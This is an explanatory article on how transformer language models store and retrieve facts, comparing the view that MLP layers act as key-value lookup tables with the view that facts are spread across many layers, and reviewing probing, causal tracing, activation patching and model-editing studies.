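# Where language models store facts, and whether new facts join what they already know

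## What a stored fact is and how researchers look for it

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and in the process the model learns many facts. Given the words "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", it continues with "German". It has no database to consult, so the answer must come from its parameters. Researchers disagree about where in the parameters such a fact is stored and in what form.

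Most papers on how models store facts treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, give the example (Angela Merkel, mother tongue, German). They write the triple as (e, r) → a, where the prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the answer, which papers also call the object or the attribute. The triple is a convenience, since real sentences often express several relations at once. For this reason, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which takes its facts from Wikipedia articles, does not limit each fact to a single relation.

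A test of storage also needs facts that are hard to guess. "German" is a weak test because a model could infer it from Merkel's career in German politics. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only four relations, chosen because their answers are hard to infer: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author.

### One prompt on its way through a transformer

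ChatGPT, Claude and most of their rivals use an architecture called the transformer. A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "Merkel" may be one token or several. The model then looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding, which doesn't yet reflect the surrounding text. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare the embedding to a basic definition of the token, which is enough to guess "pie" after "apple".

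From here on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, passes it through 32 transformer layers, each made up of an attention layer and then an MLP layer. Both compute something from the stream and add the result to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one transformer layer as

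$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

where $h$ is the residual stream. Over all the layers, the final vector is the embedding plus the sum of everything the attention and MLP layers have added. This is what allows a researcher to ask how much any one of them contributed.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head adds to the current position. Information only moves forward, so the position of "Merkel" can receive information from "Angela" and "mother tongue" but can't send any back to them. The model makes its prediction from the last position, the word "is", so whatever it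 has stored about Merkel must reach that position to affect the prediction.

MLP layers process each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ turns the vector into a much longer one, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ suppresses weak entries, and $W_2$ returns the result to the original length ($b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned constants). Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealised example with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head has already brought "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". $W_1$ responds to the two names together, $\sigma$ removes accidental matches, and $W_2$ turns the strong "Michael Jordan" signal into "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". In the simplest case, one weight links Michael Jordan to basketball. Real models represent far more features than they have neurons,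 so the links usually connect directions in the vector space rather than single neurons.

Beckmann also points out that the same multiplication can be read in two ways. It looks like retrieval if each input is seen as a trigger that scales a stored row of numbers, and like pattern detection if each output is seen as a combination of many inputs. To tell the two apart, Beckmann proposes dividing the largest weight leading into an output by the sum of all the weights leading into it. A result near 1 would point to retrieval, but Beckmann has not run the test.

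After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the vector at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. "German" should have the highest probability.

Hochman and colleagues sum up the usual account of what happens in between. Early attention layers gather the parts of the name at its last token. MLP layers then load attributes of the person into the vector at that position, and most of the dispute is about this step. Finally, the last position in the prompt extracts the attribute that the relation specifies.

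### Storing, retrieving, stating and using

Saying that a model "knows" Merkel's mother tongue can mean four different things, and a model can meet one of these definitions without meeting the next.

A language model stores facts in its weights. If the weights link Merkel to German, that link exists even while the model is processing a recipe. The model retrieves the fact during a run, when the prompt triggers the link and the answer enters the residual stream. Beckmann compares storage and retrieval to a distinction in philosophy between dispositional beliefs, which a person holds even when asleep, and occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment.

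Calderon and colleagues measured how often models store a fact but fail to recall it, using only the models' outputs. They counted a fact as stored if a model, given the original Wikipedia passage up to the answer, got the answer right in most of eight attempts. Then they asked four plain questions about the same fact, two of them reversed to ask for the subject. By this standard GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, frontier models of 2025, had stored 95 to 98 percent of 2,150 facts, but they could not directly recall 26 to 34 percent. When the models could reason before answering, the failures fell to 11 or 12 percent. A long passage might help a model guess and so inflate the storage figure, although the selection process was meant to exclude guessable answers.

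A model may hold an answer internally and never output it. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They tested how well two methods ranked right answers above wrong ones. One used the model's own output probabilities, and the other used a linear classifier trained on its internal vectors. By this measure, the classifier found 40 percent more knowledge on average, from 14 percent more for Llama to 57 percent more for Gemma. For 9 percent of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 tries.

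Using a stored fact is even harder than recalling it. In the knowledge manipulation part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models that could give everyone's birth month with perfect accuracy, then fine-tuned them on 25,000 examples asking whether a person's birth month was even. The models failed on people outside those examples unless they first wrote out the month. They also failed almost completely to identify a person from a set of attributes. Large models have since overcome much of this second problem. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5, without reasoning, recalled 74 percent of its stored facts when the question ran in reverse, against 82.9 percent in the normal direction. The results may differ because text on the web often states a fact in both directions, while Allen-Zhu and Li's training data never did.

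### Probes, patches and invented people

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's internal vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its weaknesses. For example, a researcher could collect the vectors at the last token of several thousand names, train a linear classifier to predict each person's mother tongue, and test it on names held back from training. If the classifier succeeds, mother tongue is linearly readable at that point in the model.

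A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) demonstrates this for image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count very accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, yet changing those vectors had no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, changing the vectors flipped the answer, although probes recovered little of the count. A probe's failure is therefore also weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information. Gekhman and colleagues' classifier is a probe too, so its success shows that the vectors contain information about the right answer, but not that the model could act on it.

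Researchers use activation patching to find out what a model actually uses. They replace an internal vector during one run with the vector from another run and check whether the output changes. For example, they can save the vectors at "Bill Gates" in "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is" and insert them at "Angela Merkel" in the original prompt. If the model now answers "English", the vectors at that position affect the answer. Hochman and colleagues overwrote the subject's vectors in this way from the point where the answer had become available, and both models they tested lost the correct answer in more than 94 percent of cases.

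Patching can show that the model needs a layer, but not that the layer holds the fact, because the result looks the same in three different cases. The layer may fetch part of the answer from its weights. As Hochman and colleagues note, it may also only prepare the subject's vector so that a later layer can do the fetching, or convert an answer that is already there into a usable form.

Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, tried to separate these roles. They asked Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct which continent various countries are in, and took the difference between its vectors for two questions, for example one about Kenya and one about China. They removed the directions that tracked the continent from this difference, then reversed the remaining component in the model's vector. This still shifted both the answer and the continent information in later layers. A vector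 can evidently change the answer by directing later layers to a different fact, without containing that fact. The separation is approximate, since Wei and colleagues estimated the continent directions from only six countries and some continent information may have survived the removal. Barez and colleagues caution that a component with a strong effect may still be a small part of the mechanism, because a model can process the same information in several places.

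Both methods have a problem when the model has learned from the web, because researchers can't be sure what it was trained on or whether the test question was in that data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people. Each had six attributes and a short biography with sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so a model would rarely guess one correctly. Models trained on a single biography of each person could reproduce the text word for word but answered only about a tenth of the test questions correctly. This failure would be very hard to establish with web data.

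Small models trained on such text may not resemble large ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts the same design, argues that they do, citing earlier studies of how each kind of model stores and uses knowledge. That seems reasonable for the basic mechanisms, but the training data differ from real facts. Except for the employer's city, each attribute is drawn independently at random, so one doesn't help predict another. Real facts about a person are correlated, as with Merkel's mother tongue, her nationality and the office she held, which are all tied to Germany. Learning only unrelated facts does little to make a model arrange people by similarity, so these experiments may make storage look more like a list than it is in a model trained on the web.

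### Why the form of storage matters

The oldest of the three main views is that facts are entries in a lookup table, in which particular MLP layers link a vector for the subject to the answer and each fact has something like an address. Hochman and colleagues defend a rival view, that a fact is spread across many layers, often in more than one usable version. The geometric view is that facts are positions in a learned space, where the closeness of two entities' vectors reflects how the entities are related, even if they never appeared together in training.

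Model editing changes chosen weights so that the model gives a new answer. This is straightforward if the fact is stored in one place, but if the model stores several versions, an edit may miss some. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that the same fact depends on different parameters in different tasks, so a corrected model might give the new answer to a direct question but the old one in other tasks.

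Another risk in removing a fact, such as someone's private data, is that the model may still store it after it stops stating it. A probe can pick out answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples of the model's output, and Gekhman and colleagues warn that such hidden knowledge could surface unexpectedly.

The lookup view and the geometric view lead to different expectations about adding knowledge. Any new entry can be added to a table without connecting to the others. In a learned space, if training puts the vector for a new company or a newly elected politician in the right place, it could gain many relations from its neighbours without further training.

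## The view that facts are entries in a lookup table in the MLP layers

According to the lookup view, some of a model's MLP layers work like a table in which each entry pairs a subject with things the model has learned about it. This kind of storage is called associative memory. A weight matrix links key vectors to value vectors, and the keys can be arbitrary and nearly unrelated to one another.

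In its strongest form, the view holds that a band of MLP layers looks up a fact while the model processes the last token of the subject's name, with each layer adding part of the result. A fact doesn't need its own neuron or layer. MLP layers are a natural place to look, since they hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. The view is still in use. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) works with MEMIT, a 2022 editing method that treats facts as key-value memories in MLP layers.

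### The first matrix as keys, the second as values

The key-value reading of a trained language model goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They wrote out the MLP formula one neuron at a time. Without the constants $b_1$ and $b_2$, it becomes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i$$

where $k_i$ is a row of the first matrix, $W_1$, and $v_i$ is the matching column of the second, $W_2$. Geva and colleagues call the row a key and the column a value. (These are separate from the keys and values inside attention heads.) The dot product $k_i \cdot h$ measures how well the incoming vector matches the key, and $\sigma$ removes poor matches. The layer then adds up the values, each in proportion to how well its key matched.

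This algebra holds for any MLP, so it doesn't show what the keys and values contain. To investigate the keys, Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 247 million parameters and 4,096 keys per layer. They sampled ten keys per layer, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the first nine layers, the patterns mostly concerned wording. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". In the higher layers, the patterns more often concerned topics, such as television shows.

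The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary, then checked whether the top-ranked token matched the next word in the text that most activated the corresponding key. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance, but the great majority of neurons still had no match.

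These results are decent evidence that MLP neurons detect recognisable patterns. They are much weaker evidence that the neurons store facts, because "ends in 'substitutes'" is not a fact about anything. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons, so if the layer is a lookup table, reading from it usually means combining hundreds of rows. In at least 68 percent of 4,000 test inputs, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single value. When it did match one, it was a common word like "the" or "of" in 60 percent of cases.

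Later work has been more favorable to single neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that they are nearly as interpretable as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to break a model's internal vectors into interpretable parts.

### Causal tracing

To find out where a model recalls facts in particular, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing. It is a form of activation patching that runs the same prompt three times:

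1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every internal vector.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle". The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of embeddings, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved vector, at one token position and one layer. The rest of the model then runs as usual.

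If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored vector carried something that the model needed. The indirect effect of a vector is the size of this recovery:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, completed correctly. The right answer's probability averaged 27.0 percent in the clean run and 8.5 percent in the corrupted run, so a restoration could recover roughly 18.6 percentage points.

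| What they restored | Position | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|
| One residual-stream vector, layer 15 | Last token of the subject | 8.7 points |
| Ten MLP outputs in a row, centred on layer 17 | Last token of the subject | 6.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs in a row | Last token of the subject | 1.6 points |
| Ten attention outputs in a row, centred on layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | About 8 points |

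Vectors just before the prediction matter, as expected. The new finding was the early site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. A single vector there recovered nearly half of the loss, and the MLP layers contributed about four times as much as attention.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLP layers were responsible for the effect of restoring a vector at the subject's last token. They restored the vector as before, but froze all the MLP outputs at that position in their corrupted state. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of it. An intact early vector therefore helps only if the middle MLP layers can process it, and by the higher layers that processing has already happened. Freezing attention in the same way produced no such difference between lower and higher layers.

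From this they proposed that each middle MLP layer receives a vector encoding the subject and outputs remembered properties of that subject. The outputs add up, and attention in high layers copies the sum to the last position. They also conjectured that a fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle MLP layers. If so, its location is less specific than the comparison with a lookup table suggests. Their rank-one editing method, ROME, is based on this hypothesis.

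Some individual cases don't fit the averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word of the name. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame", which looks more like a guess from a French title than a stored fact about this woman. More important for the lookup view, restoring the output of a single MLP layer generally had a negligible effect. The 6.6-point effect came from restoring ten layers at once, about a fifth of the model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), the paper that introduced MEMIT, accordingly treats a range of MLP layers in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, as jointly responsible for recall.

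These are early results on models that are now old and small. Meng and colleagues also found a similar early site in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, but attention in the first layers mattered more in those models than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that attention might store a larger share of the facts there.

The pattern holds in some newer models but not others. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the tracing on Gemma-2-2B and finds that MLPs matter most, relative to attention, in layers 3 to 10. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the early MLP site in four models. Two of them are diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), however, places factual recall in Qwen models more in attention than in the MLP layers.

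Wide windows can also mislead. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced the diffusion model LLaDA-8B with windows of ten layers and found two peaks, at layers 0 to 8 and 18 to 25, both of which seemed to come from the MLP layers. It attributes the second peak to the windows adding up effects from neighbouring layers. When the researchers restored one layer at a time, no MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03, whereas attention in the first layer reached 0.23. The early layers recovered the answer only when restored together. This fits a lookup that is spread across many MLP layers and depends on what attention first writes into the subject's position, rather than a table in a single layer.

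### From the subject's name to the answer

Causal tracing shows where a model needs intact information about the subject, but not what the MLP layers add to that information or how the model extracts the answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied both questions in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are again older models. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct answer is "Apple".

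Recall starts when attention gathers the parts of the name at its last token, "Music". The MLP layers then enrich the vector at that position. To measure this enrichment, Geva and colleagues converted the vector into a ranking of the vocabulary, took the top 50 tokens, and calculated the share that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. In GPT-2 XL, this share was 4.1 percent for the average of the subject's embeddings and rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. The top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark", although the prompt did not call for any of them. When the researchers cancelled the output of ten early MLP layers at this position, the share fell by about 88 percent, compared with less than 30 percent when they cancelled attention instead.

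Finally, attention extracts the answer. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the subject over a window of several layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60 percent in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45 percent, at earlier layers. The last position seems to receive the relation first, then use it to pick an attribute from the subject's vector. In 68.2 percent of the prompts, at least one attention layer's update to the last position had the final answer as its top token. The same was true of the MLP layers in 31.3 percent.

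In the subject's vector, the eventual answer ranked about 1,000th on average in a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens. Attention brought it to the top, so it was doing more than copying the most prominent attribute. Extraction also depended on the enrichment, since giving attention the subject's vectors from early layers reduced the extraction rate by up to half.

Work by Geva and colleagues suggests that attention heads store some facts, whereas the lookup-table view holds that they only move facts stored in the MLP layers. In 30.2 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, they found an attention head whose own weights linked a token of the subject to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, 150 heads contained such links, and some contained hundreds. The analysis is approximate because it tests the heads on plain embeddings instead of the enriched vectors they normally receive.

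Other studies describe the last step differently. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies two attention heads that, in prompts about capitals, carry the country's name to the last position. If so, part of the conversion from country to capital takes place there rather than at the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) attributes recall to several mechanisms whose contributions add up.

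### A memory made of outer products

Geva, Schuster and colleagues had treated each neuron as one entry. Meng and colleagues instead treated the whole matrix $W_2$ as the memory, an idea from the 1970s. Their key for a subject is the pattern of activity across all the neurons in the layer, and the value is the vector the layer should output.

To store one fact, multiply the value, written as a column, by the key, written as a row. The result is a matrix called their outer product. To store many facts, add the matrices up:

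$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

To recall a fact, multiply $W$ by a query vector $q$:

$$Wq = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q)$$

The output is a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by the similarity between its key and the query. If the query equals one key and is orthogonal to the others, only that key's value contributes to the output.

Suppose a memory has to store three mother tongues: German for Angela Merkel, English for Bill Gates and French for Emmanuel Macron. The values have three dimensions, one for each language, so that German is (1, 0, 0), English is (0, 1, 0) and French is (0, 0, 1). The keys have four dimensions:

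- Merkel: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)
- Gates: (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5)
- Macron: (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5)

Each key has length 1, and the dot product of any two is 0. The sum of the three outer products is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 & 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $W$ by Merkel's key gives (1, 0, 0), which is German with no component of the other two languages. Unlike in the one-neuron-per-entry reading, no single neuron stores this fact. Each column of $W$ is the contribution of one neuron. The first column, for example, is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so the first neuron contributes equally to all three languages.

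Now let Macron's key be (0.7, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1). It still has length 1, but its dot product with Merkel's key is 0.8, perhaps because the model represents the two European leaders similarly. The third row of $W$ changes to match, so Merkel's key now returns (1, 0, 0.8). German still scores highest, but the overlap between the keys has raised French to 0.8, an effect called interference. If we added a fourth fact, about another French speaker whose key overlapped Merkel's just as much, French would score 1.6 and the memory would give the wrong answer.

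Even with three facts, a slightly inaccurate query is enough to cause an error. Suppose that the vector reaching the memory is (0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3) instead of Merkel's exact key:

| Macron's key | Query | German | English | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal to Merkel's | Exact | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Orthogonal to Merkel's | Inaccurate | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Overlapping with Merkel's | Exact | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
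| Overlapping with Merkel's | Inaccurate | 1 | 0 | 1.04 |

Solving for the matrix that best maps all the keys to their values, instead of simply adding outer products, partly fixes this. Meng and colleagues model $W_2$ this way. In this example, the solution returns exactly (1, 0, 0) for Merkel's key even when Macron's overlaps with it. But for the inaccurate query it still makes the error, returning 0.47 for German and 0.67 for French.

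Four dimensions have room for only four orthogonal keys. Large models have thousands of dimensions, and randomly chosen vectors in that many dimensions are almost orthogonal. A memory can therefore hold many more keys than it has dimensions if a little interference is acceptable. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) uses this near-orthogonality to construct a single matrix that returns, for each token, how likely every other token is to follow it.

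Real models do produce errors that look like interference. In the experiments of Geva, Bastings and colleagues, GPT-2 XL's vector for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, ranked "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" highly, but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Overlapping keys would explain this, but so would a learned space in which Southeast Asian countries lie close together.

The formula also isn't specific to MLP layers or to storing facts. Each step of gradient descent, the usual training method, adds to a matrix the outer product of an error signal and the input that caused it. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that any linear layer trained this way can therefore be rewritten as a memory of its training data. This includes the matrices inside attention layers, and layers in networks that store no facts.

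### Building a memory without training

If MLP layers can serve as associative memories, it should be possible to write one down directly. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, do this for the gated MLPs common in modern models, which multiply two transformed copies of the input together. ("Hebbian memory" is another name for the outer-product memory.) Given a list of keys and the value that belongs to each, their basic recipe has three steps:

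1. Fill two matrices, $A$ and $G$, with random numbers.
2. Multiply each key by $A$ and by $G$, then multiply the two results entry by entry. This gives a longer vector of features, $\phi(k) = (Ak)\odot(Gk)$.
3. Build the output matrix $B$ as a sum of outer products between the values and these features, divided by the number of facts $F$.

The finished layer is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = B\,\phi(x), \qquad B = \frac{1}{F}\sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top$$

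This is the memory from the worked example, with $\phi(k)$ in place of $k$. The random features help because, up to a constant factor, the dot product of $\phi(k)$ and $\phi(q)$ is on average the square of $k \cdot q$. An overlap of 0.1 between two keys shrinks to 0.01, while a perfect match stays at 1. The overlap of 0.8 between Merkel and Macron would shrink only to 0.64, so similar subjects still interfere.

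Garcia and colleagues say that an MLP stores facts if, for every key, the right value scores higher than every other value. They call its lead over another value the margin. A barely positive margin is enough when the query is exact, but inside a transformer the query comes from attention, which mixes in some of the surrounding text. They tested this with 2,048 random facts and prompts full of junk tokens. The MLP alone could answer correctly as soon as the margins were positive, but the transformer became accurate only once they were clearly above zero. The inaccurate query in the table above fails for the same reason.

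The basic recipe is wasteful, so the paper also gives improved versions that correct for overlapping features or fit $A$ and $G$ to the data by solving equations. These versions still use no gradient descent. The best one needs about six to ten times as many parameters as a trained MLP to store the same facts, but the number of parameters it needs grows with the number of facts at the best rate theory allows.

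Because such an MLP holds a known list of facts, researchers can swap it for one that holds different facts. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) did this with an earlier construction in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*. In the newer work, Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer around an MLP that held one set of random facts, then replaced that MLP with one that held a different set. The transformer answered from the new set without further training, so it had learned to query the MLP rather than memorise the answers elsewhere.

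They also tried swapping on sentences about 16,384 books and their authors. They assigned different authors to 1,638 of the books, made a new MLP for the revised list and put it into the transformer. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines results on the changed facts, rephrased questions about them and the facts that should have stayed the same, swapping reached 0.999 and the best conventional editing method reached 0.550. These figures come from MLPs they had trained by gradient descent. With a constructed MLP, which had to be twice as wide, the score stayed above 0.98, against 0.847 for the best competitor. Swapping also has the advantage of starting from a complete list of everything the MLP should contain, which an editor of an ordinary language model doesn't have.

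The experiments show that a transformer can use an MLP as a replaceable table of facts, but not that transformers do so in ordinary training, and some details suggest otherwise. Garcia and colleagues had to remove the residual connection after attention and keep two of attention's matrices fixed during training to make the swap between random sets work. When they tested the transformers only on the facts from training, without the swap, the same number of MLP parameters supported two to eight times as many facts. They take this as a sign that attention had begun to store some of them. In the book experiment, every title and every author was a single token, and a separate small module handled the grammar.

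The paper's title comes from a theorem that seems to close this gap. It states that any MLP is exactly a Hebbian memory, after a correction for correlations between its features. To see why, take a collection of inputs $x_i$, record the MLP's own outputs $y_i = B\phi(x_i)$, and build a memory from these pairs:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{F}\sum_i y_i\,\phi(x_i)^\top\Big)\Sigma^{-1} = B\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1} = B, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{F}\sum_i \phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top$$

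The result is the original matrix $B$. This works for any inputs varied enough for $\Sigma$ to have an inverse, whether or not they have anything to do with facts, and even for an untrained MLP with random weights. The theorem is useful for calculating interference, but it can't show that a trained model has an entry for Merkel.

Garcia and colleagues came closest to a real language model by recording inputs and outputs of a middle MLP layer in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, as it processed Wikipedia text. Their constructed MLP could store thousands of these input-output pairs, and the size it needed grew with the number of pairs as the theory predicts. So the method works on the crowded, uneven vectors of a real model. But the pairs came from arbitrary tokens, and the experiment tested the constructed MLP, not how Qwen's own layer stores information. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, a post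 by Garcia, Liu and colleagues about the same work, lists as an open question how pretrained models store facts.

To answer it, researchers would need a prediction that could turn out wrong. For instance, if a pretrained model's MLP layers work like the memory in the example, adding noise to Merkel's vector should produce the mother tongues of the people whose keys overlap most with hers, in proportion to the overlap.

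## The view that each fact is spread over many layers and neurons

Meng and colleagues had to restore ten MLP layers together to bring back a sizeable part of an answer's probability. Those ten layers could still be compared to a table, a comparison Hochman and colleagues reject. They call the idea that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading". They argue that several layers have to process the subject before the model can answer, and that the model often has a second route to the same answer.

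### Finding the layers that a fact needs

Their method uses two operations on the subject's vectors, which in the standard example are those at "Angela" and "Merkel".

The first operation, "lock", freezes the subject at a chosen layer. The researchers copy the subject's vectors after that layer into the same positions at every later layer. The rest of the prompt runs as usual, so the word "is" still passes through all the layers and can use the subject's frozen vectors. If they lock "Angela Merkel" too early, the model continues with something like "The". They start at the embeddings and lock one layer later each time until the model answers "German". In the example this happens at layer 9, so the model can give this answer without processing the subject's vectors further.

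The second operation, "isolate", tests which of the earlier layers the model can do without. It requires another prompt with a different answer, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose subject is also a person and has the same number of tokens. To test a path through layers 4 and 8, the researchers make three changes:

1. They feed the embeddings of "Angela Merkel" directly into layer 4.
2. They feed the output of layer 4 directly into layer 8.
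3. At the layers in between and before, they fill the subject's positions with the vectors for Bill Gates.

The third change matters because later positions can attend to the subject at every layer. With this change, they pick up information about Bill Gates at the skipped layers. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need information about Merkel from those layers.

A greedy search then builds the path by always taking the longest jump that works. In the example, a jump from the embeddings to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but a jump to layer 4 still gives "German", so layer 4 joins the path. The longest jump that works from there is to layer 8. The search continues until it reaches layer 9, or until locking the latest layer on the path gives the right answer.

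Hochman and colleagues call the result a minimal path. Every layer on it is needed, because skipping one would require a longer jump than the longest one that worked. A shorter path may exist, because the search never reconsiders a jump. To look for a second path, they run the search again and let the path end anywhere up to the model's last layer.

### Path lengths and backup paths

They ran both searches on LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), using 2,000 prompts for each model. The models answered all of these prompts correctly, with a single token.

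| Average per path | LLaMA, first path | LLaMA, second path | Qwen, first path | Qwen, second path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer where the path ends | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Length, counting the embedding as one step | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

The great majority of facts needed more than one layer. Most of the paths ended in early layers, though for some facts they ran to layer 15 or even 20.

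The word "non-contiguous" in the paper's title fits Qwen better than LLaMA. In Qwen, 78.6 percent of the first paths skip at least one layer, and the average path skips two of the nine layers available to it. In LLaMA, only 33.1 percent skip any. The average LLaMA path uses about five of the first five or six layers, so the main result for LLaMA is that it usually needs its first few layers. One would expect the same result if those layers were only assembling the name.

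The search found a second path for 80.1 percent of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7 percent in Qwen. Earlier researchers had seen something similar when they disabled the attention heads that normally did a job and backup heads took over. It is unclear whether the models use the second paths in an ordinary run, because Hochman and colleagues forced the subject through them. They acknowledge that the paths may be unused remnants of training. They add that a greedy search with only two limits probably misses many paths, so the real redundancy could be greater.

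The Bill Gates vectors might have distorted the results, so the researchers repeated the searches without them, filling the skipped layers with the subject's own vectors from the most recent layer on the path. The lengths hardly changed; LLaMA's first paths averaged 5.88 steps instead of 5.91. But the second paths ended about four layers later in LLaMA and almost three layers later in Qwen. The number of steps seems to be a fairly stable property of the task, while the location of the second path depends partly on the search method.

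### What a necessary layer might be doing

Hochman and colleagues infer from these paths that models store facts across layers, but the paths don't show this directly. As with any patching result, a necessary layer may only prepare the subject's vector or convert an answer already present. If layer 6 alone linked Merkel to German, the search could still return a path of several layers.

The second paths are a better argument for distributed storage. If a single layer stored the fact, every path would have to include that layer, so two paths with no layer in common would rule out a single store at the subject's position. However, the figure of about 80 percent includes any second path that differs at all from the first, even if the two share some layers.

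The researchers also joined the beginning of the first path to the end of the second. At least one such hybrid gave the right answer for 35.4 percent of the prompts in LLaMA and 32.8 percent in Qwen. Different layers can evidently do the same job, but that job could be retrieving the fact or converting the vector.

Some evidence suggests that the layers do more than assemble the name. If they mainly did that, the full name should be recoverable somewhere along the path. Hochman and colleagues looked for it with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into another prompt and has the model generate text from it. Their prompt was a list of entries such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", with a placeholder at the end for the subject's vector. They recovered the full name from only 12.9 percent of the first paths in LLaMA and 9.1 percent in Qwen. This evidence is fairly weak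 because, as with a probe, a failure may only mean that the method can't read the vector.

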